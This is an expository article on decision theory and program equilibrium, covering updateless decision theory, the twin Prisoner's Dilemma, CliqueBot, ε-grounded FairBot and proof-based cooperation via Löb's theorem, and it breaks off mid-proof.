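# Cooperation, bargaining and commitment between agents that can read or predict each other

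## The problem: acting well against others who can predict you

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Game theory studies the same question when the outcome also depends on what other agents choose. In both fields, the usual method is for each agent to form an expectation about the others and pick the best reply to it. This method can fail when the others can work out beforehand what the agent will do, perhaps because they run the same program, have read its code, or know it well. Their behaviour then depends on its choice, even though nothing it does when choosing can causally affect them.

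### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard example is a two-player game in which each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D) without knowing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 had a pair of colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom can stay silent or testify against the other. In the payoffs below, the row player's result comes first, and higher numbers are better.

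| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An action is dominated if some other action does better whatever the other players do. Cooperation is dominated here because it earns 2 against a cooperator, where defection earns 3, and 0 against a defector, where defection earns 1. So a player who cares only about its own payoff will defect. It only needs to know its own payoffs to decide this, not whether the other player is rational.

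A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. If one player switches from mutual defection to cooperating, its payoff drops from 1 to 0, whereas if one player switches from mutual cooperation to defecting, its payoff rises from 2 to 3. But both players do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection, so moving to it would be a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Flood and Dresher seem to have taken the game as evidence that Nash equilibria are not always the natural solutions of games.

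Players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation because each can punish the other's defection in later rounds. A binding contract can also make cooperation possible. In a single round with no contract, the argument for defection seems conclusive.

### Two identical agents

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) tested that argument on a case where the two players are the same. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of AI systems smarter than people. They wanted to define a procedure that takes a description of an environment and an agent inside it, and identifies the best action available to that agent. Nobody could run such a procedure, but it would serve as a standard for the shortcuts that real systems take, since it is hard to trust a shortcut without knowing what it is meant to approximate.

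MIRI announced the paper in December 2014 as the second of six reports on its research agenda (*New report*, 2014). Soares and Fallenstein (2015) posted it to a preprint server in July 2015, by then as the extended version of a paper accepted by AGI-2015, a conference on artificial general intelligence.

The test case is one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each knows that the other is identical, and they cannot communicate. Because a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, the two agents are bound to make the same choice.

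Causal decision theory, the academic standard, is the view that an agent should pick the action whose effects are best. Soares and Fallenstein use a version built on Judea Pearl's causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. To evaluate an action, one finds the node that stands for it, cuts every arrow leading into that node, sets its value by hand and follows the arrows out. In the twin game neither agent's action causes the other's, so setting one leaves the other where it was. Let p be the probability that the other agent cooperates. Then:

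- Cooperating yields 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p.
- Defecting yields 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1.

Defection comes out exactly 1 ahead whatever p is. Both agents do this sum, both defect, and each walks away with 1.

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) takes into account that the same program determines both agents' actions. If the program outputs "cooperate", both agents cooperate and each gets 2. If it outputs "defect", both defect and each gets 1. The agent therefore cooperates, even though it still cares only about its own payoff.

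The causal calculation goes wrong because it holds p fixed while the agent's choice varies. With a twin, p is 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects. Substituting these values into the two formulas gives 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, which is the updateless answer.

Perfect copies are rare, but Soares and Fallenstein suggest that cooperation also looks prudent against an opponent that matches the agent's action 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Cooperating is worth more as long as the opponent matches more than 75% of the time. An AI system whose programmers can predict it with decent accuracy could be in this position.

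Many decision theorists, including David Lewis, Allan Gibbard, William Harper and James Joyce, reject the conclusion. They hold that defecting against one's own copy is rational, because each agent does better by defecting whatever its copy does. Soares and Fallenstein concede that if a programmer can rewrite one agent after the copying and before the game, the right rewrite is to make it defect. But they also show that causal reasoning gives different advice at different times. A causal agent that can rewrite itself before the copying will turn itself into a cooperator, since that causes the copy to cooperate too. If it gets the same chance just after the copying, it will decline, even though neither its preferences nor the game has changed.

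### Choosing a policy before seeing anything

Wei Dai proposed UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Soares and Fallenstein find two separable ideas in it. The first is policy selection. A policy assigns an action to each possible observation. An updateless agent picks the policy it judges best before observing anything, then takes the action that policy assigns to what it sees. In most decision theories, the agent takes its observations into account first and then looks for the best action given them.

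The two methods usually agree, but they give different answers in Soares and Fallenstein's Counterfactual Blackmail problem. An AI system has grown rich on the stock market. An honest researcher, who can perfectly predict any agent whose source code she has, has obtained the system's code. She has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost both of them at least 150 million dollars. Once deployed, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the system can stop it only by wiring her 100 million dollars in that time. She is very risk-averse, so she will deploy the virus only if she is quite sure that the system will pay.

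Suppose the virus is out and the demand has arrived. Paying costs 100 million and refusing costs at least 150 million, so a causal agent pays. The researcher foresaw as much, which is why she deployed the virus. Now compare whole policies:

| Policy on receiving the demand | What the researcher does | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Predicts payment, deploys the virus | 100 million dollars |
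| Refuse | Predicts refusal, does not deploy | Nothing |

The updateless agent selects the second policy, and because it would refuse, the researcher never makes the demand. Refusing can be the better policy even if her predictions are imperfect. Suppose she always deploys against an agent that would pay, and sometimes deploys by mistake against one that would refuse. Refusing then costs, on average, 150 million times her error rate, which is less than the 100 million that paying costs as long as she misjudges fewer than two in three refusers.

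Policy selection is harder to accept in one of Dai's own examples than when it defeats a blackmailer. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin in front of an agent that holds 100 dollars. On heads, the predictor asks for the 100 dollars. On tails, it gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying gives the agent an average of 5,050 dollars (nothing on heads, 10,100 on tails), while a policy of refusing leaves it with 100. So the updateless agent pays after the coin has landed heads, even though paying can no longer bring it anything.

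Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* objects to this using Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if she expects the player to leave behind a second box holding 1,000 dollars. In a version with transparent boxes, the player can see the contents, and taking both boxes guarantees 1,000 dollars more than taking one. Schwarz calls taking both the rational choice, though he grants that most people who do so leave with 1,000 dollars and almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million. On his view, some situations reward irrational people. In *Functional Decision Theory*, which presents a later theory of the same family, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue that this complaint would be fair if the predictor rewarded a way of thinking, such as choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. But she rewards only the action she expects,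 which any agent can take.

Much of this dispute depends on whether the question is what to do once the virus is live or what sort of agent to build, given that others will inspect it. On the second question, Soares and Fallenstein point out that causal reasoning also favours building an agent that refuses. A causal theorist can accept this and still maintain that refusing once the virus is live is a mistake, even though it is better to build an agent that will make it. But anyone writing a program for others to read has to decide what sort of agent to build.

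### Changing what an algorithm outputs

A causal agent can still give in to blackmail even if it chooses among whole policies. Soares and Fallenstein change the blackmail story so that the researcher obtained the agent's original source code long ago and bases her decision on what an agent running that code would do. Nothing the agent does now has any causal effect on that old copy, so a causal agent treats the prediction as settled and pays.

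The second idea in UDT deals with this. To judge an action it won't take, an agent has to imagine a world in which it does take it, which philosophers call a counterfactual. In a causal counterfactual, we change the physical action and keep everything it doesn't cause. In a logical counterfactual, we change the output of the agent's decision algorithm, along with everything else that depends on that output.

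Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difference with two graphs of the twin game. The causal graph has one node for the agent's action and one for the opponent's, each with an arrow to the agent's payoff and no link between them. If the agent sets the first node to "cooperate", the second doesn't change, so the graph allows an impossible world in which one twin cooperates and the other defects. The logical graph adds a node for the algorithm itself, with an arrow to each action, and the agent intervenes on that node. Setting it to "cooperate" makes both actions "cooperate", so the agent compares only the payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with the payoff of 1 for mutual defection.

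Dai states the idea in terms of programs. If program S returns Y on input X, then every program that calls S on X receives Y. Another program that always gives the same outputs as S must also return Y on X, even if it never calls S. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one add 6288 and 1048 and display 7336 can be fairly sure the other will give the same answer to the same sum.

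This sort of dependence is stronger than correlation, and an agent that acts on correlation alone can be exploited. Evidential decision theory, the main rival of the causal theory, is the view that an agent should choose the action it would be gladdest to learn it had taken. Such an agent also cooperates with its twin, because learning that it had cooperated would be good news. But Soares and Fallenstein show how it can be exploited. An investor faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. A researcher who already knows whether there is a scandal, and can predict the investor, sends a letter asking for 100 million only if there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. The letter states this rule. On receiving it, an evidential agent reasons that paying would mean there is no scandal, so it pays, even though the payment has no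 causal or logical influence on the scandal. An evidential agent loses about 100 million on average, while an agent that refuses to pay loses 0.6 million.

### What Soares and Fallenstein left open

Drawing the upper node is easy when both players run the same code, because it is clear where the arrows go. Soares and Fallenstein had no general rule for drawing them. An opponent described as "copy the agent 80% of the time" clearly depends on the agent's algorithm. The dependence is much less clear for an opponent whose program never mentions the agent but tends to agree with it, or for one that acts on a rough model of how the agent thinks. Changing the agent's output should presumably change something about these opponents, but nobody could say what. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), their wider research agenda, lists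 this as an unsolved technical problem. They ask whether the same algorithm written in another programming language counts as a copy, and how to treat one that behaves identically 98% of the time.

Another difficulty arises when opponents are also reasoning about UDT, because each side's choice then depends on what it concludes about the other's. The paper's most precise version of UDT searches for formal proofs of what each policy leads to, and it may find none when others are searching for proofs about it.

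Some opponents profit from being easy to predict. Suppose two players each name a number from 0 to 10 as their share of a sum. A person who knows only that the agent predicts well can name 9 and leave the agent to settle for 1. Soares and Fallenstein found it unsatisfactory that better foresight could leave an agent worse off, but they offered no remedy.

Soares and Fallenstein wrote that game theory "informs, but does not define" their inquiry, because they wanted a procedure that works even where no clean line separates an agent from its surroundings. The test for a Nash equilibrium, for example, has one player change its choice while the others keep theirs, but in the twin game a player faces its own copy and cannot change its choice alone.

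Their agenda does mention one setting where the dependence between players can be inspected. Mihály Bárász and colleagues had recently built a model of games in which each agent sees the others' source code and acts on what it can prove about them. Some of their agents cooperated in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma without being exploitable.

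## Programs that read each other's code: matching and simulating

The model that Bárász and colleagues used was then about thirty years old. In 1984 Preston McAfee described games between programs that read each other, and J. V. Howard came to the same idea in 1988. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge's *Program equilibrium* (2013) credits Howard with introducing it, while Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces it to McAfee. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gave the formal definition and the general theorem that later work relies on.

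### Submitting a program instead of an action

A program game is built on an ordinary game, called the base game. Each player submits a program that takes the text of the other programs as input and outputs an action, or probabilities for several actions. The players get the payoffs that the base game assigns to those actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a set of submitted programs where no player can gain by changing only their own program.

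Tennenholtz had in mind software agents that act for people online, such as eBay's bidding proxies. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. Caspar Oesterheld, who has done much of the later work on the subject, gave a more recent example in an interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026). He suggested that a charity could publish the code of the AI system that manages its donations, and others could read the code before deciding how to deal with the charity.

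For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz has both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the two submitted texts are identical and defects otherwise. Later writers call this program CliqueBot. The table gives the payoffs when it plays against itself, DefectBot (which always defects) and CooperateBot (which always cooperates), with the row player's payoff first.

| | CliqueBot | DefectBot | CooperateBot |
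|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **CooperateBot** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match and the remaining CliqueBot defects. The player who switched then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are less than 2, so neither player gains by switching, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the one-round game.

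Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium. DefectBot defects whatever it reads, so a player facing one can't earn more than 1 by switching to another program, and it already earns 1 with its own DefectBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if a pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium of the base game, then two programs that always take those actions are a program equilibrium. Letting programs read each other therefore adds a cooperative equilibrium to the Prisoner's Dilemma without removing mutual defection as an equilibrium.

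The best program depends on what the other player is likely to submit. CliqueBot does at least as well as DefectBot in every column of the table, but the full program game contains every program anyone could write, including one that cooperates with DefectBot's exact text and defects against everything else. DefectBot earns 3 against that program and CliqueBot earns 1.

CliqueBot's author doesn't need updateless decision theory. The other program reads the submitted text before acting, so the text has a causal effect on the other side, unlike an action in the twin game. An ordinary causal reasoner who expects to meet CliqueBot will therefore submit CliqueBot.

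A program can check whether its opponent is a copy of itself without storing its own full text, which would make it infinitely long. Tennenholtz gives each program both submitted files, so it only has to compare file 1 with file 2. Oesterheld notes that programs that see only their opponent's code can make the same check, because programmers know how to write quines, programs that reproduce their own source code.

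### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz went on to work out which payoffs program equilibria can produce in any game. His answer depends on how badly the other players can hurt someone who doesn't go along with them. A player's threat point, or minimax value, is the lowest payoff that the others can hold it to when it makes the best reply it can to what they do. For player i it is

v_i = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's actions of i's expected payoff),

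where the others may choose their actions at random, each independently.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, cooperating costs the cooperator 1 and gives the other player 2. If the first player cooperates with probability x and the second with probability y, the first expects 1 − x + 2y and the second expects 1 − y + 2x. The first player's best reply is always x = 0, which earns it 1 + 2y. The second player can reduce this to 1 by setting y = 0. The game is symmetric, so the threat point is 1 for each player.

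Payoffs are feasible if some choice of strategies produces them on average, and individually rational if every player gets at least its threat point. Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are both feasible and individually rational. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems because the original one, that repeated play can sustain almost any outcome, was well known in the field before anyone published it.

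In Tennenholtz's proof of the theorem, all the players submit the same program. It contains the strategy each player should follow to produce the chosen payoffs and, for each player, the strategies the others can use to hold that player to its threat point. When the program runs, it compares the other submitted texts with its own, one by one. If player 3's text differs, it plays its part in punishing player 3. If all the texts match, it plays its part in the agreed outcome. A player who submits a different program gets at most its threat point, which is no more than it would have got by submitting the shared one.

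No equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma can give a player less than 1, since it could switch to DefectBot and guarantee itself at least 1. Many outcomes above that level are possible, and some are lopsided. Suppose the shared program tells the first player to always cooperate and the second to cooperate 60% of the time. The first then expects 1 − 1 + 1.2 = 1.2, and the second expects 1 − 0.6 + 2 = 2.4. Either player would get 1 or less by deviating, so this is also an equilibrium. The second player would gladly propose this program, and within the theorem, the first could respond only by proposing a different one.

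Tennenholtz's players randomise independently, and in some games this lowers their payoffs a lot. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which each player either fights or relinquishes. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0, and if neither does, both get 0. Choosing the one fighter by a fair coin flip would give each player 5 on average. If each player independently fights with probability f, each gets 10f − 8f² on average, which is at most 3.125.

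Kalai and colleagues close this gap for two-player games. Their players choose commitment devices, which are any means of fixing in advance how one will respond to the other's device, such as a program or a lawyer with a known temperament. To get the effect of a shared coin, the players use a jointly controlled lottery. Each might pick 0 or 1 at random, with one of them fighting if the numbers match and the other if they differ. If either player picks 0 and 1 with equal probability, both outcomes are equally likely, so neither player can bias the result alone. With such devices the players can reach every individually rational payoff, including those that need coordinated randomness. The commitments are also voluntary, because each player can still choose an action of the base game directly, and the opponent's device cannot react to which action it chose.

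### Why exact matching is fragile

The folk theorem allows a great many equilibria, and a later section on bargaining discusses how the players might choose among them. The programs in the proof also have a practical weakness, because their texts must match exactly.

Suppose one programmer writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writes "if the two programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The programs follow the same rule, but they defect against each other because their texts differ. An extra space or a changed comment has the same effect. Soares and Fallenstein asked whether the same algorithm in another programming language counts as a copy, and for CliqueBot it doesn't. Programmers who can talk beforehand can agree on one text, as Oesterheld told Filan, but that is much harder for people who work separately, at different times, on programs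 that do more than play one game. A program could carry a list of other texts that it accepts, but its author would have to know them all in advance.

Cruder checks on the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament, from around 2014, in which many programs looked for a particular word in the opponent's code. As he remembered it, the winner contained the right words but defected anyway. Filan entered a later contest for short, fast programs, where many entrants searched the opponent's code for a string that meant "I will cooperate with you". Each person could enter up to three programs and bet on the winner. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was probably to have all three cooperate with one chosen program and defect against the rest, and to bet on the chosen program.

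Researchers want "robust" equilibria, which survive harmless differences between programs, but they have not agreed on a precise definition of the term. The usual informal test is that a program should respond to what its opponent does, not to how the opponent is written. This test is hard to apply. As Filan pointed out, the two versions of CliqueBot above do behave differently, since each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's.

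### Running the opponent

A program can find out what its opponent does by running it. The simplest program of this kind runs its opponent with its own code as the input and copies the result. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, regardless of how those two programs are written.

The rule fails when two such programs are paired. Program A starts by running B on A's code. B starts by running A on B's code, and that copy of A starts by running B again. No run can finish before the one inside it, so neither program ever outputs an action.

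Limiting the number of levels doesn't help in any obvious way, because B starts a fresh run of A's original code, which begins counting from zero. Even with unlimited computing time, commitments that depend on each other's actions can fail to determine a single outcome. Kalai and colleagues observe that if both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma commit to matching the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the commitments. If one commits to matching and the other to mismatching, no outcome fits. Their solution is to have each commitment device respond to the opponent's device rather than to the action that device takes, as CliqueBot does.

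Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way to keep the simulation and still get an answer. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, has two steps:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate at once.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program on this program's code and do whatever it does.

(The name comes from FairBot, an older program that cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will.)

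When two ε-grounded FairBots meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first, and so on. At each level, the run has a chance ε of cooperating without simulating its opponent. The chance that the chain is still going after n levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. When a run finally cooperates, each run above it copies that move, so the two programs cooperate with certainty even when ε is small. The chain takes 1/ε runs on average.

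To see whether this is an equilibrium, suppose one player submits the ε-grounded FairBot and the other submits a program that cooperates with it with probability p. The grounded program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Putting this into the payoff formula from the folk theorem, the other player expects

1 − p + 2(ε + (1 − ε)p) = 1 + 2ε + p(1 − 2ε).

If ε is below 1/2, the expected payoff rises with p, so the best reply is to cooperate fully and earn 2. At exactly 1/2 every p earns the same, and above 1/2 the best reply is to defect. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore in equilibrium whenever ε is at most 1/2. Oesterheld's limit is 2/3 because he uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for a lone defector.

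A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit and slower to run:

| ε | DefectBot earns against it | It earns against DefectBot | Average runs when it meets itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 100 |

The ε-grounded FairBot can be exploited slightly, since it cooperates with DefectBot a fraction ε of the time. It also cooperates with CooperateBot, earning 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. But unlike CliqueBot, it can cooperate with programs whose code differs from its own. It treats any two opponents that act alike the same way, and it punishes a small random departure from cooperation only slightly. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that it also cooperates with FairBot, whereas CliqueBot and FairBot defect against each other. Simulation also has an advantage when the opponent is something like a large neural network,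 which is easy to run but very hard to prove anything about.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The comparison is quite exact if one reads the chain of simulations from the inside out. The innermost run is the first round, where the program cooperates without observing any move. Each run outside it is a later round that responds only to the round before, and the outermost run is the last round, the only one that determines the payoffs. In an ordinary repeated game with a known end, players are tempted to defect in the last round. Here the program cannot behave differently in the last round, because a simulated program receives the same input as a real one.

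The same construction works for any strategy in a repeated two-player game, provided the strategy depends only on the opponent's previous action. With probability ε the program plays the strategy's opening move, and otherwise it simulates the opponent and responds to the simulated action as the strategy would. Oesterheld proves that the program inherits properties of the original strategy, so that it draws the same responses from opponents in a single round as the strategy does over many rounds.

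### Three or more players

With three players, a program has to simulate both of the others to predict what they will do. Suppose each program stops at once with probability ε and otherwise simulates both others. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows that the expected number of simulations is infinite if ε is 1/2 or less, because the top program starts 2(1 − ε) on average, these start 4(1 − ε)² more, and so on. If ε is below 1/2, the programs may never finish. A run ends if it stops at once or if both of the runs it starts end, so the probability h of ending satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h². The smaller solution, h = ε/(1 − ε), is the relevant one. With ε = 0.1, the programs reach a decision only about 11% of the time.

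Players can sometimes sustain cooperation if each simulates one other player, chosen at random, and copies it. Cooper and colleagues try this in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including itself, and each defector keeps 2. With probability ε, a player cooperates without simulating anyone. A player who defects gains 1 but loses 1 for every other player who defects in response. If one player defects with probability q, each of the others defects with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε), because it may copy the defector directly or copy the third player, who may have copied the defector. This makes defecting unprofitable for ε up to 1/3.

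The workaround fails when the punisher needs to know whether a defection was itself a punishment. In another of their games, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to everyone, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can do nothing, move 3 from player 2 to player 3, or move 3 from player 3 to player 2. A player gains 5 by defecting, so deterring it takes two punishments of 3, one from player 1 and one from the other player, who defects in return. But if player 1 runs only player 3's program and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 3 is the culprit or is punishing player 2. Cooper and colleagues check the ways of dividing up the simulations and find that none makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

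In their solution, each program works out which round of the imaginary repeated game it is in before it simulates anything. Every program receives a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and looks for the first one below ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The third number is the first below 0.1, so the program is in round three. To see round one, it runs all the programs on the sequence starting from 0.04. To see round two, it runs them on the sequence starting from 0.35. It then chooses its action based on what happened in both rounds. Every simulated program is in an earlier round than the program that runs it, so the process has to stop, however many players there are.

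The number of calls still multiplies, because each simulated program simulates all the rounds before its own. For small ε the average running time is infinite, even though the programs always finish. But most of the calls are repeats, because with n players there are only n different runs per round. If the programs store and reuse each result, the average running time becomes finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

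### What simulation can and cannot reach

How much this method achieves depends on whether the programs share their random numbers. If they all receive the same sequence, they agree on which round it is and on what happened in earlier ones. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case. For any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its threat point, these simulating programs can reach those payoffs in equilibrium for some small enough ε. The programs can also use the shared numbers to coordinate their randomness, so the feasible payoffs include ones that require this, such as 5 each in the game of fighting and relinquishing. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, had earlier used a shared random device to make several simulating programs stop together, in games where players have private information and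 can choose whether to reveal it.

If each program has only its own private sequence, the theorem still holds for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is such a game, because its payoff formula is 1 − x + 2y. Simulating programs can therefore sustain both mutual cooperation and the uneven split of 1.2 and 2.4. Private sequences are also enough in the game where player 1 has to identify the culprit, when ε is below 1/6.

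For other games Cooper and colleagues found a gap, which they illustrate with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects gets 14 and the rest get nothing, except that a second defector can also get 14. The third option is to hire a lawyer. A single lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does. Two pirates can therefore hold the third to 9, so full cooperation is an equilibrium when the programs have a shared sequence.

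Suppose instead that the sequences are private and pirate 1 submits a program that defects only if the number just after the first one below ε is less than 3/4. When pirate 2's program simulates pirate 1, it supplies numbers from its own sequence. Since it shortens the sequence only from the front, the number that decides whether pirate 1 defects is the same in every round it simulates. So in its simulation pirate 1 defects in every round with probability 3/4 and in none with probability 1/4. The same is true of pirate 3's program, independently. If both respond to a defection by hiring a lawyer, they do so together only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.75 pieces. If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 averages about 10.66. Either is more than the 10 it would get from honest cooperation.

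Other kinds of simulating program can do better than these. In a trust game that Cooper and colleagues describe, player 1 has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to player 2, who receives double. Player 2 can then be fair, returning 4 and keeping 2, or greedy, keeping all 6. Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program once and sends the money if the result is fair. If player 2 is greedy with probability q, its expected payoff is (1 − q)(2 + 4q). This is 2.25 when q is 1/4, compared with 2 when player 2 is always fair, so player 2 gains by sometimes being greedy. If player 1 instead runs the program twice, on independent random numbers, and sends the money only when both results are fair, player 2's expected payoff is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q). This is highest when q is 0, so player 2 does best by always being fair. The method works because player 2's program doesn't simulate anyone, so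 player 1 can run it any number of times.

Programs of this kind can't solve the pirates' problem. Cooper and colleagues consider all programs that use their opponents' code only by running it, directly or through other such programs, and that don't use the threat of running forever. They define a program's time step as the number of levels deep its simulations go on a given run. A program can be written to defect only when its time step is at least some number t, and other programs will detect this only when their own time steps are at least t + 1. Suppose pirate 1 defects whenever her time step is at least t, where t is the largest number that her time step reaches with probability 3/4 or more. Punishing her by defecting is too weak, since she still averages at least 10.5. For lawyers to deter her, pirate 2 has to detect her defection at least 3/4 of the time, so his time step must reach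 t + 1 that often. But then he could defect whenever it does, and to deter him, pirate 1's time step would have to reach t + 2 at least 3/4 of the time, which contradicts the choice of t. Without shared randomness, simulation therefore can't achieve every equilibrium that exact matching can, and Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which ones it can achieve.

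## FairBot: cooperating when cooperation can be proved

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by proving it. A proof can establish a program's output without running the program, much as one can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even without adding every pair. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents agents that act on such proofs. Two of these agents cooperate in a single round even if their texts differ, and neither needs the random stopping rule that keeps programs that simulate their opponents from running forever.

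### Searching for proofs

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for whole-number arithmetic. A proof in PA is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A computer can check such a list line by line, so a program can search for a proof of a given statement by generating every possible text, shortest first, and checking whether each one is a proof of it.

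PA is a theory of numbers, but Kurt Gödel showed how to code texts as numbers, so "program P outputs C when it reads program Q" can be written as a statement of arithmetic. If P does stop and output C, PA can prove it with a proof that follows the run step by step. Duclaux and colleagues therefore describe a successful simulation as a proof of what the simulated program does. But PA can also prove things about a program without tracing its run, and FairBot depends on such proofs.

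A proof is a text, so it also has a number. There is therefore a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when some number codes a PA proof of X. Logicians write this sentence as □X and read it "box X" or "X is provable". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes □X, which can appear inside a PA proof, from "PA proves X", which is a claim about PA made from outside it.

The box obeys three rules, in which → means "implies":

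- **Necessitation.** If PA proves X, then PA proves □X. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, and PA can carry it out.
- **Distributivity.** PA proves □(X→Y) → (□X→□Y). Given a proof of X→Y and a proof of X, one can join them to get a proof of Y.
- **Provable provability.** PA proves □X → □□X. This is necessitation carried out inside PA.

PA does not in general prove □X→X, "if X is provable, then X is true". For example, if X is "0 = 1", then □X→X means that PA never proves 0 = 1, in other words, that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

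### The FairBot rule

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It cooperates with CooperateBot because PA easily proves that CooperateBot always cooperates. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, it cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects against DefectBot.

Soundness also makes FairBot unexploitable. Whenever FairBot cooperates, PA proves that the opponent cooperates, so the opponent does cooperate and FairBot earns 2. An opponent therefore can't earn 3 against FairBot, only 2 if both cooperate and at most 1 if FairBot defects. Any program that reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot is thus a best reply to it.

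A proof search with no length limit never ends if no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating FairBot as a formula of arithmetic that is either true or false of a given opponent. They note that a real program with a high enough length limit also cooperates with itself. A later section covers such programs.

It is harder to see what happens when two FairBots meet. They could both cooperate, in which case PA has a proof that they do, or both defect, in which case it has no such proof. Nothing obvious rules out either outcome. Defection may seem the better guess, because one FairBot would apparently have to prove that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on, and no finite proof could contain that chain.

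### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb's theorem, which he published in 1955, settles the question:

**If PA proves □X→X, then PA proves X.**

PA has no general rule "if X is provable, then X" because, by the theorem, it can prove this only for those X that it also proves. Logicians often read this as a limit on what PA can establish about its own reliability. The theorem is useful for FairBot because a program's author can write the program so that □X→X is provable, and PA then proves X.

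When FairBot plays against an exact copy of itself, let X be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By definition, FairBot cooperates if X is provable, so if X is provable, it is true. PA can prove this implication, □X→X, from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves X, so FairBot's proof search succeeds and it cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues reproduced his proof with his permission.

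Payor (2023) gives a short proof of Löb's theorem in a comment on his own post, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*. The proof uses a helper sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □(L→X), the statement that PA can prove that L implies X. Such a sentence exists by the diagonal lemma, the arithmetic counterpart of a quine. If PA proves □X→X, then it also proves each of the following lines.

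1. **L → (□L→□X).** By definition, L gives □(L→X), and distributivity splits this box in two.
2. **L → □L.** L is equivalent to a sentence that begins with a box. By the third rule, anything provable is provably provable, so L gives □□(L→X). Since PA proves that □(L→X) is equivalent to L, the inner part can be replaced by L.
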